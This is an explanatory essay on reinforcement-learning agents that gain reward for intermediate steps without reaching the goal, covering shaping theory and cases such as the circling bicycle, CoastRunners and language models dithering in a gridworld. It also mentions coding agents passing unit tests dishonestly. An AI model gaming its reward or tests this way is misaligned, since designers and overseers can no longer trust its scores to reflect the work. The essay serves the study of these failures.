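# When Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Rewarded for the Means and Miss the End: The Cases and the Evidence

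## How a reward can treat a means as an end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program's designers assign to what happens. Researchers have used the method to make robots walk, to play board games, to steer simulated cars and to train language models. The program often finds ways of collecting reward that its designers had not thought of. This is much of the method's appeal, but it is also a hazard, because the program collects the reward whether or not it does what the designers wanted.

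Designers and people who judge a program's behaviour often reward useful steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Sometimes the program then collects the reward for the steps and never reaches the goal.

### Reward and value

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduce the field's vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, using examples that include a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The *agent* is the program that makes the robot's decisions. At each step it is in some *state*, simplified here to whether the battery is high or low, and it picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to the charger. The *reward* is the number it receives at that step. Each can brings 1, a flat battery brings −3 because someone has to rescue the robot, and the trip to the charger brings 0. A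 *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The can robot's work has no natural end, and one measure of performance on such tasks is the average reward per step over the long run.

The *value* of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. Returning to the charger earns no reward, but being charged has a high value because a full battery lets the robot collect many more cans. Suppose a designer who wants to rescue the robot less often adds a reward of 1 for every step it spends plugged in. The robot then earns as much by sitting on the charger as it would by finding a can at every step, with no risk of a flat battery. Unless cans are very plentiful,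 it earns the most by staying there.

The *true reward* is the reward function that would state exactly what the designer wants, which in this story is cans, and the *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on. The two nearly always differ. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down, so every agent works from an approximation. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), attributes part of the difficulty to effort. With enough time a designer could in principle spell out her preferences, but she has to build the agent before she has done so. An agent is usually said to be *reward hacking* when it obtains high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted, whatever the cause. Marklund and colleagues concede that most recorded examples are benign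 and that a designer can typically repair the reward once the problem appears.

The true reward in chess is unusually easy to write down. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), define it as 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other position, ignoring draws. Winning is a *terminal goal*, something the player wants for its own sake. Keeping the queen is an *instrumental goal*, which the player wants only because it helps achieve a terminal one. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even when doing so loses the game, so the reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

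### Why designers pay for steps anyway

That advice is hard to follow when the goal is far away. An agent that starts out acting more or less at random may never reach the goal, and so never get a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, extra rewards for steps towards the goal, to speed up learning. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes this as the most straightforward answer to sparse reward, but notes that naive shaping can change the task so that the best policy no longer does what the designer intended.

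A reward for staying near the centre of the lane helps a simulated self-driving car learn quickly to keep to the road. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), combining this reward with the existing safety rewards can also leave the car trailing slower vehicles indefinitely. The survey still concludes that shaping works and that designers should examine its side effects carefully. Builders of language models face the same trade-off. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists step-by-step progress signals among the ways to speed up training, but adds that every further component gives the policy something new to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of an agent that fills in web forms. If each completed field earns a point by itself, the model learns to fill in fields and never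 submits the form.

The effect of a bonus depends on how it is given. A bonus that the agent can collect only once may affect which route it takes, but it cannot build up. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes and a delayed finish. Potential-based shaping rewards progress but provably leaves the best policy unchanged, because it rewards only changes in a score that the designer assigns to states.

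### The definition and a three-state example

Carelessly rewarding an agent for intermediate steps can fail badly, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows with a small example. The paper also describes why one might hope such rewards would do little harm. People value sensible intermediate states, so an agent rewarded for reaching them should do the task roughly as a person would.

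They begin with a definition. *Conflation* occurs when a proxy reward pays for an instrumental goal as if people wanted it for its own sake. Write r for the true reward of a state, V for its value under the best policy, and r̂ for the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β between 0 and 1 (0 itself excluded) such that, in every state,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

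The constants c and k are included because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change which policy has the highest average reward. Apart from these constants, the proxy is a mixture of the true reward and the value function, and β is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function, and at β = 0.1 it is nine parts true reward and one part value. Because the task in the example never ends, a plain total of rewards would grow without limit, so V counts each step's reward relative to the best achievable average. Adding a constant is also safe here because the task never ends. Where an agent can shorten or prolong an episode, an extra unit of reward at every step rewards the agent for prolonging it.

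The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it chooses "move" there, it has only a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

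Under the true reward, the agent should keep moving. A full round then takes 1/ε steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, and the agent earns M − 1. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it earns 19 units of reward in an average of 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step.

Now let the proxy pay some amount x at the instrumental goal and leave the other rewards alone. Staying there earns x at every step. A full round earns M + x, but over 1/ε + 2 steps. Staying is better as soon as the payments for the other 1/ε + 1 steps of the round add up to more than M, which is to say once

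x > εM/(1 + ε)

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this threshold is 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the terminal goal. With ε = 1/100, it is about 0.2. The following figures use ε = 1/15.

| Payment at the instrumental goal | Proxy average from staying there | Proxy average from going round | Policy that maximises the proxy | True average reward of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the true reward) | −1 | 1.12 | go round | 1.12 |
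| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | go round | 1.12 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.25 | stay | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.29 | stay | −1 |

Performance drops abruptly when the reward for the instrumental goal rises above 1. A reward of 1 is already far from the true value of −1, but it doesn't lower performance. A slightly larger reward takes the agent from the best possible average true reward to the worst, which is also below the 0 it would earn by staying idle in the common state. Marklund and colleagues later proposed using what happens when no agent is deployed as the baseline that separates helpful from harmful performance. If idling in the common state represents that baseline, the agent at the instrumental goal is harmful.

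Marklund and colleagues illustrate the effect with a reward of M/20, "for small ε and large M". By the formula above, M/20 is enough to trap an agent only if ε is below 1/19, so it would not work with the ε of 1/15 in their diagram.

The diagram is still helpful. Each corner of its triangle represents spending all the time in one of the three states. The available policies fill only a flat sliver along the bottom edge, because the agent can spend at most one step in 17 at the terminal goal. Because the sliver is so flat, a small change in the reward's direction moves the best point from the top of the sliver to its far end, at the instrumental goal.

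### How slight is slight?

The calculation with x changed one reward by hand. The formal definition mixes value into all three rewards and gives a similar answer. With M = 20, ε = 1/15 and the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the value of the terminal goal, so mixing in even a little value raises its reward a lot. A β of about 0.13 is enough to make staying at the instrumental goal optimal. At ε = 1/100, about 0.06 is enough.

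The paper's main result, Theorem 1, generalises this. For any degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof is in the appendix of the longer version, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and uses the bounds ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.1, these are ε < 1/30 and M > 900. The bounds are stricter than necessary, as the smaller numbers above show.

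For each degree of conflation, there is some environment in which it does harm, but this does not mean that even a trace of conflation is dangerous in every environment. At ε = 1/15, the appendix's formulas imply that β must exceed about 0.07 for harm to occur, however large M becomes. Below that, the agent does what its designer wanted. A designer who knew M and ε could work out how much reward she could safely give for the intermediate step, but in practice she seldom knows either.

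Warnings against rewarding subgoals are much older than this paper, as its authors acknowledge. What they add is the claim that a slight degree of conflation can suffice, together with two properties of an environment that make it so sensitive:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

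The example shows why both conditions are needed. If the agent could leave the common state at once (ε = 1), the threshold at M = 20 would be 10, half the reward for the terminal goal, and a designer would have to be very careless to exceed it. If the agent could not linger at the instrumental goal, it would collect the reward there once per round, on its way to the terminal goal, and that reward would only encourage it to set off.

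In many ordinary tasks, reaching the goal ends the episode and with it all further reward, so an agent rewarded along the way can earn more by never finishing. Most practical algorithms discount later reward, multiplying it by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. An agent one step away from a final reward of 20 would therefore do better to stay where it is if staying earned more than 0.2 a step.

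Marklund and colleagues offer a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists expose these patients to triggers for the compulsion and ask them to resist it, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts would probably give credit for the short abstentions. The AI could then receive reward indefinitely from a patient who keeps managing one minute, but would receive no more from one who is cured and leaves. They grant that any well-meaning provider would notice this and patch it, but they worry that another instrumental goal would then need another patch.

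Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general theorem to future work. In slides for a talk on the paper, Infanger, Marklund and Van Roy state an informal version for general environments in which instrumental states are easy to return to and true reward is sparse. This version is best read as a conjecture. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, since no reward that a person writes or a network learns is likely to be an exact mixture of r and V. They still expect people's hopes of future reward to strongly influence learned rewards, because people who compare two stretches of behaviour tend to favour the one that looks more promising, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. The strictness matters less for the example, because the calculation with x did not require an exact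 mixture and needed only an over-rewarded state in which the agent could remain.

### Recognising a real case

Nobody can measure β for a racing game or a language model, so real cases need a rougher test. An incident is a clear instance of conflation doing harm if it meets four requirements:

- (a) What the designer or rater paid for is a real step towards the end.
- (b) The proxy pays for that step in its own right, whether or not the end follows.
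- (c) The agent pursued the step at the expense of the end.
- (d) A change of reward, or a comparison run without the payment, shows that the payment was the cause.

Requirement (b) excludes some intermediate rewards. *What Broke & Why* recommends counting such rewards only if the agent reaches the real goal. Points for filled fields, for example, would count only if the agent submits the form, so the agent would gain nothing by stopping before then.

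For (c), the strongest evidence is a proxy score that rises during training while performance on the task, assessed independently, gets worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this pattern as its working signal of over-optimisation, but cautions that it can miss cases, such as when an agent exploits the reward from the start of training or raises the proxy score while the quality of its work stays flat.

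Requirement (d) is the one that anecdotes usually fail. An agent that stops about halfway to its goal may have found the policy that earns the most proxy reward. It may also be unable to get any further, in which case it would fail even without the reward for the means. A third possibility is that finishing would earn the most proxy reward, but the agent does not learn to finish. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output if that output earns more proxy reward than the policy's current average but less than the best output. A comparison run without the reward for the means shows whether that reward did harm or the goal was out of reach all along. To tell whether the agent found the policy with the most proxy reward or stalled before reaching it, one has to compare the total proxy reward for finishing with the total for not finishing.

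Requirement (a) separates conflation from rewarding a faulty measure of success, a different fault that is easily confused with it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that earns reward for each unit test its program passes. The tests are a measure, because passing them is evidence that the program works rather than a stage in making it work. The agent can therefore go wrong by passing them dishonestly, and researchers have built a benchmark, ImpossibleBench, to catch this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes the tests in each of its tasks as contradicting the written specification, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction when they set aside a learned reward function that seemed to reward a game-playing agent for almost catching a suspect.

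If nobody could fake the thing that earns the reward, cheating on tests would stop and the reward would work as intended. But the can robot would still be sitting on its charger, because it really is charging. Better checking fixes a faulty measure but not conflation, where the designer has to change what she rewards or how often she rewards it.

The same machine can have both faults. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells an old thought experiment about a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess. The robot might close its cameras, or it might make messes in order to clean them up. Closing the cameras defeats the measure of mess. Making messes increases the reward only if the robot is rewarded for each mess it clears, and clearing a mess is a real step towards a clean room, so the mess-making case meets (a) and (b). The robot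 is imaginary, so it offers no evidence on (c) or (d).

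## The bicycle that rode in circles and the robots that kept touching the ball

The best-known early case of a reward for progress going wrong involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent first to keep the bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal without falling. The bicycle's trajectories inspired the cover of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

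Randløv describes the balancing task in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent observes the angle of the handlebars and how fast it is changing, as well as the bicycle's tilt and the speed and acceleration of that tilt. It then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The reward is −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 otherwise. The agent has solved the task when it can stay up for 1,000 seconds, in which time it covers 2.8 km. The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the total reward that follows each action in each state. After every step it corrects the estimate for the latest action and, to a lesser degree, those for the actions just before it.

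That reward did not favour any direction, so for the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it. In their first experiments, they did not penalise driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres "around the starting point", according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They noted that their reward function had encouraged this.

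### What the bicycle circled, and why it matters

Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre gained on the goal and 0 for each metre lost. On a circle with a radius of 20 m, the bicycle gets 40 m closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and 40 m further away during the other, so each lap earns 40. If the reward were −1 for each metre lost, a lap would earn 0. Riding straight to a goal 1 km away earns 1,000 along the way. The circling bicycle matches that after 25 laps, or about 19 minutes at the speed of the balancing task, and can keep earning reward after that.

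In some later accounts, the bicycle circles the goal. But a circling bicycle would have stayed at the same distance from the goal, so it would have earned no reward for progress.

The circle's location also suggests how the agent came to ride it. While the goal is far off, riding straight towards it earns 1 for every metre, whereas circling earns 40 for every 126 metres, about a third as much. An agent that prefers its reward sooner would therefore do best to ride most of the way to the goal first. It might then circle near the goal if the reward for arriving were too small to make up for the reward lost when the episode ends. If a bicycle circles its starting point instead, its training probably stalled on a behaviour that the one-sided reward encouraged, short of the policy that earns the most proxy reward.

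Later experiments fit this reading. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that Randløv and Alstrøm tuned the shaping reward by hand to trade off balance against direction, and their paper reports solving the combined task. But some circling remained. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, gives figures from work Randløv published in 2000, also with shaping rewards. That agent took 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to first reach the goal. Even then it tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 km to reach a goal 1 km away. The one-sided reward may well explain why the first bicycle stayed near its starting point, but the circling must have had some other source too, perhaps that a steady turn is easier to learn than a straight line.

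Martin showed that the goal was reachable by trying 100,000 steering rules with randomly chosen weights. Of these, 549 took the bicycle to the goal in all 30 attempts, and more than half of those followed a nearly direct route. He also trained an agent with a reward that fell as the bicycle leaned over or pointed away from the goal. After 40 to 60 falls the agent could stay upright, and soon afterwards it was riding almost straight to the goal every time. But Martin had changed the learning method as well as the reward, so his result doesn't show which change caused the success.

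The bicycle meets the four requirements for a clear instance of conflation fairly well. Driving towards the goal is a real step in reaching it, the bicycle was rewarded for doing so whether or not it arrived, and it kept collecting that reward near its starting point. The evidence that the reward caused the circling is good but imperfect, because hand-tuning changed more than one thing and some of the circling remained afterwards.

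Designers now usually penalize the bicycle for riding away from the goal. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cosine of the angle between the bicycle's direction of travel and the direction to the goal. The cosine is 1 when the bicycle heads straight for the goal and −1 when it heads straight away, so it averages about zero over a lap if the goal is distant.

### The soccer robots

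Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the shaping reward. Besides the bicycle, they told of a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly.

The story is usually credited to David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a team for simulated robot soccer in the late 1990s. It is an anecdote that illustrates the fault well but is weak evidence that it occurs. The usual retellings do not give the size of the reward or the number of training runs, and they include no comparison with robots trained without it. Touching the ball is a real step towards scoring, and the robot apparently pursued it at the expense of play, but nothing shows whether the robot would have played better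 without the reward.

### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng and colleagues proposed a way to reward progress that neither the bicycle nor the soccer robot could have exploited. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher the more promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

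Here γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the extra reward is just the change in the score. Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, and only the scores at the two ends of the path count. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so it earns no extra reward.

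For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward is then 1 for each metre the bicycle moves towards the goal and −1 for each metre it moves away, so a full lap earns 0. For the soccer robot, the potential could be 1 while the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. The robot would gain 1 when it touches the ball and lose 1 when it stops touching it, so a hundred taps would earn no more than one tap.

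Klassen gives a small example with four positions in a row, leading to a goal. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. The agent then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so with no discounting it should never finish. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives -4. The round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything. The added rewards total 9 on every route from the first position to the goal, however much the agent wanders.

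With discounting, an agent can receive extra reward at every step for staying in one state and still gain no advantage over leaving for the goal. If γ = 0.99 and the state has a potential of −100, an agent that stays there receives −99 + 100 = 1 extra at every step, for a discounted total of 100 if it stays forever. An agent that leaves and reaches a goal with a potential of 0 collects the same 100, because the discounted sum of the extra reward is always γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which here equals 0 + 100.

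The proof that the best policy never changes is short. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. This equals the expected reward for the step plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, turns the reward for the step into the shaped reward, R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and each Q into Q minus the potential of its state. So Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the equation that defines the best achievable total in the shaped task. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the actions keep the same ranking. As Klassen notes, the same identity holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original.

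Conflation rewards the agent for *being* in a high-value state. A designer who knew the value function could instead use it as the potential and reward the agent for *reaching* such a state. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent would then receive about 16.8 on arriving at the instrumental goal, 2.1 more on moving to the terminal goal, and −18.9 on returning to the common state. It would get nothing beyond the true reward of −1 per step for staying at the instrumental goal, so it would keep cycling through the three states.

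### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse in 1999, that any shaping reward without this form may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any such reward, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy for the worse. So if a designer knows nothing about how the agent's actions change the state or what the true reward is, only potential-based shaping is sure to be safe.

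The theorem concerns guarantees across all environments, so other shaping rewards can still work in a particular one. Martin's reward for pointing at the goal is not potential-based, since a bicycle that pointed the right way without moving would keep collecting it. But his bicycle could not stand still, and it rode to the goal. Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker with another reward that lacked the theorem's guarantee. After 10,000 episodes it walked more than 10 m on average, compared with less than 8 m without shaping.

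Other designers have blocked the loop by hand. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find their way through street photographs to a goal, and gave them early rewards once they came within 200 m of it. At 150 m from the goal, a single photograph earned half as much as arriving. To stop agents from looping around the goal to collect early rewards, the designers gave them only once per place and only while the distance was falling. An agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route, but the designers left the early rewards out of the scores they reported, so the extra reward could not inflate their results.

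### The grid-world experiments

A guarantee that shaping does no harm is of little use unless shaping also speeds up learning. Ng and colleagues tested whether it does in grid worlds. In the simplest, which Klassen describes, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid, has to reach the opposite corner, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction.

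The potential is minus the estimated number of steps to the goal. An attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so a state d squares away should need about d/0.8 steps and has a potential of −d/0.8. Each square of progress then earns a shaping reward of 1.25. Away from the edges, an attempt to move towards the goal earns 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, which exactly cancels the reward of −1 for taking a step. An attempt to move away receives a total of −2 on average. The agent can therefore tell a good move from a bad one almost at once. Without shaping, every move receives −1, and the difference only shows up once the agent has reached the goal. The experiments also included a potential half as large, to test the effect of a cruder estimate.

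The second task adds subgoals. The agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state records how many it already has. With n flags collected, the potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes. Each new flag raises the potential by t/5. If t is 40, the agent earns 8 extra for each flag. It cannot collect the same flag twice, and the formula takes no account of how near the next flag is, so all the guidance comes from the flags themselves. A more finely tuned potential was also tested. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can both lead to "substantial reductions in learning time".

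Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later explained how the extra reward affects learning. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout training as an agent without it whose initial estimates of Q already include the potential. For a broad class of action-selection rules, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. Potential-based shaping thus amounts to setting the agent's first guess at Q. The guarantee holds even for a badly chosen Φ because experience can overwrite a poor guess, but the poor guess can slow learning until then.

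### What the guarantee leaves open

Choosing a good potential requires knowledge of the task. The ideal potential is the value function, and a designer who had that would already know how to solve the task. Laud calls the need for such complete knowledge unreasonable and proposes learning an approximate potential during training. He also points out that the 1999 paper shows faster learning in experiments but does little to analyse which potentials speed it up or slow it down. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* adds that a potential designed for one task seldom carries over to another, and that finding a suitable one can be extremely difficult or impossible.

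The method can help a great deal when designers know the useful steps. The same paper tested it on a puzzle in which several agents have to block laser beams for one another to reach an exit. With a potential-based reward the first time each agent crossed each beam, the group learned a good policy much faster than it did with no shaping. When the experimenters delayed the reward by one to four steps, the agents did worse with longer delays, even though the number of rewards was the same.

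The sum of the extra rewards over an episode still depends on the potential of the last state, which can cause problems when the episode ends. Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 m from the goal, its potential is minus the distance to the goal, and γ = 1. If it races 900 m towards the goal and falls, ending the episode, it receives 900 in extra reward. If it rides 200 m safely before time runs out, it receives only 200. The extra reward therefore favours reckless riding, and if the penalty for falling is small, the best policy can change. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, a condition that Klassen states for the final state when γ = 1. On the last step, the fallen bicycle then receives another 100 and the slow one another 800, so both end up with 1,000. Even a bicycle that falls at the start receives 1,000, but this gives it no advantage because the others receive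 the same total.

Finally, the theorem concerns the best policy, and training may not find it. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) compared several extra rewards in this task, using the same learning algorithm and ten training runs for each. One rewarded the car at every step for its displacement from the bottom of the valley. Getting higher is progress towards the goal, but the car eventually learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the extra reward. Since the runs with other rewards differed only in the reward, this is clearer evidence of the cause than the bicycle case.

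A potential-based version of the same reward removed the incentive to avoid the goal, but it seems to have helped the car little. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that the higher the car climbs, the more reward it loses when it rolls back, as it must to build up speed. With a reward based on a smoothed record of the greatest displacement reached during training, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not learn to avoid it. That record does not fall when the car rolls back. It depends on the history of training as well as the car's current state, so the reward lies outside the 1999 theorem, although it extends the same idea.

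## The racing boat that never finished and the arm that turned a block over

The most widely retold case of this kind involves a boat in a video game. Its reward came with the game, unlike the bicycle reward, which Randløv and Alstrøm wrote themselves. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the boat in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post on OpenAI's website.

### CoastRunners

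Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players and, according to the post, higher than a player could get by completing the course normally.

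The post offers the case as an illustration and leaves out most of what an experimental report would contain. It does not name the learning algorithm, show how the score changed during training or give the number of runs that ended in the lagoon. It also omits the number and skill of the human players and any comparison with an agent trained on a different reward. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but they report no test of this.

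### Why circling pays

An agent can hit more targets by circling than by finishing the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full race takes 60 seconds and yields 20 targets, and that finishing ends the game. If the game can last up to 600 seconds and the loop yields 3 targets every 10 seconds, an agent that circles the whole time hits 180.

Circling collects targets slightly more slowly than racing does. After a minute the circling agent has 18, and it passes 20 only on its seventh lap. It collects more overall because an agent that finishes the race gives up the other nine minutes of collecting.

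A short-sighted agent would therefore do better at the task. If the agent discounts later targets by a factor of 0.95 per second, the race is worth about 6.4 targets and circling about 6.0, so it races. With a factor of 0.99, the race is worth about 15 targets and circling about 30, so it circles. Similarly, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that when the reward is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

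A bonus for finishing would not fix the problem either. If the agent can still complete the course in the last minute, it earns the most by circling for nine minutes and then racing. It would hit 162 + 20 = 182 targets, collect the bonus, and finish very late. Counting each target only once would work much better, because the lagoon would then yield 3 targets and the course 20.

In this example the loop earns nine times as much as the race, but the real margin was far narrower. If the real agent got nearly all of its points from the lagoon, its score would have been slightly below the human average had the targets there taken a quarter longer to reappear. A design detail as small as that delay may have determined whether the agent raced or circled.

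### A boat race on a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the CoastRunners problem into an experiment that other researchers could repeat. Their grid worlds are at most ten cells by ten. Each has a reward that the agent trains on and a separate score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want.

In the boat race, the agent is meant to sail clockwise round a small track. It receives a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and −1 for every step. The hidden score is clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion over a 100-step episode.

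The agent can also step onto an arrow tile, step back off it and repeat. Each pair of steps earns 3 − 2 = 1, which adds up to 50 over the episode. Sailing round the track earns the same, because every second cell is an arrow tile. Unlike in CoastRunners, then, cheating in the grid version earns no more than doing the task.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward, and they "dither instead of completing the boat race". A2C learns only from its current behaviour and Rainbow also learns from stored experience, so the failure does not depend on whether an algorithm uses stored experience. Dithering and completing laps earn equal reward, so the agents probably settled on dithering because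 it is easier to learn. It requires the right move in only two cells, while a lap requires it in every cell.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that this is unfair to the agent, which cannot know that one way of earning 50 is better than the other. They reply that such mismatches are likely in real applications where safety matters, and that an agent should ideally infer what its designers meant. They also note that the reward is not potential-based. If it were, stepping back and forth would earn nothing extra, but neither would a full lap, so the designers would still need a separate reward for completing laps.

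### The same race with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grid to text and gave it to language models. Their episodes last 50 steps, so either policy can earn at most about 25.

Researchers trained four openly available Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, without the gap that appeared later. After training, they moved back and forth on a single arrow tile. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, compared with roughly 50 for sailing laps throughout.

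A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed round the track without any training on the task, although its instructions did not mention laps or rewards. Its visible reward averaged 24.1, almost the same as that of the models that went nowhere, and its hidden score averaged 48.4.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trained models' behaviour to a failure of exploration. The models found a rewarding move at once, and training reinforced it before they had tried a lap. This is a fair account of how they got stuck, but more exploration alone would not have solved the problem, because a lap would have earned about the same reward as stepping back and forth. One remedy the researchers tested, a training bonus for more varied output, left the behaviour unchanged at a low setting and made the output incoherent at a higher one.

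The results for other untrained models are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop and, in one episode, carried on after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao treat this as reward hacking, but it looks at least partly like poor play, because GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4 in visible reward, far less than it could have earned by sailing round. Some models may also have misunderstood the task. When the experimenters told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

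### The arm and the block

The robot arm comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which simulated a three-fingered arm and two Lego Duplo bricks. The agent had to pick up one brick and stack it on the other. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time.

The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and place it on another. The researchers therefore also rewarded the intermediate steps. They used the brick's height above the table to judge whether the arm had grasped it, since the brick could only be well above the table if the arm was holding it.

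One version of these rewards, tried during their design, measured height from "the wrong reference point on the brick", and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the bottom face of a red brick that was supposed to end up on a blue one. Flipping the brick puts its bottom face on top, which raises that face by the brick's height while the brick stays on the table.

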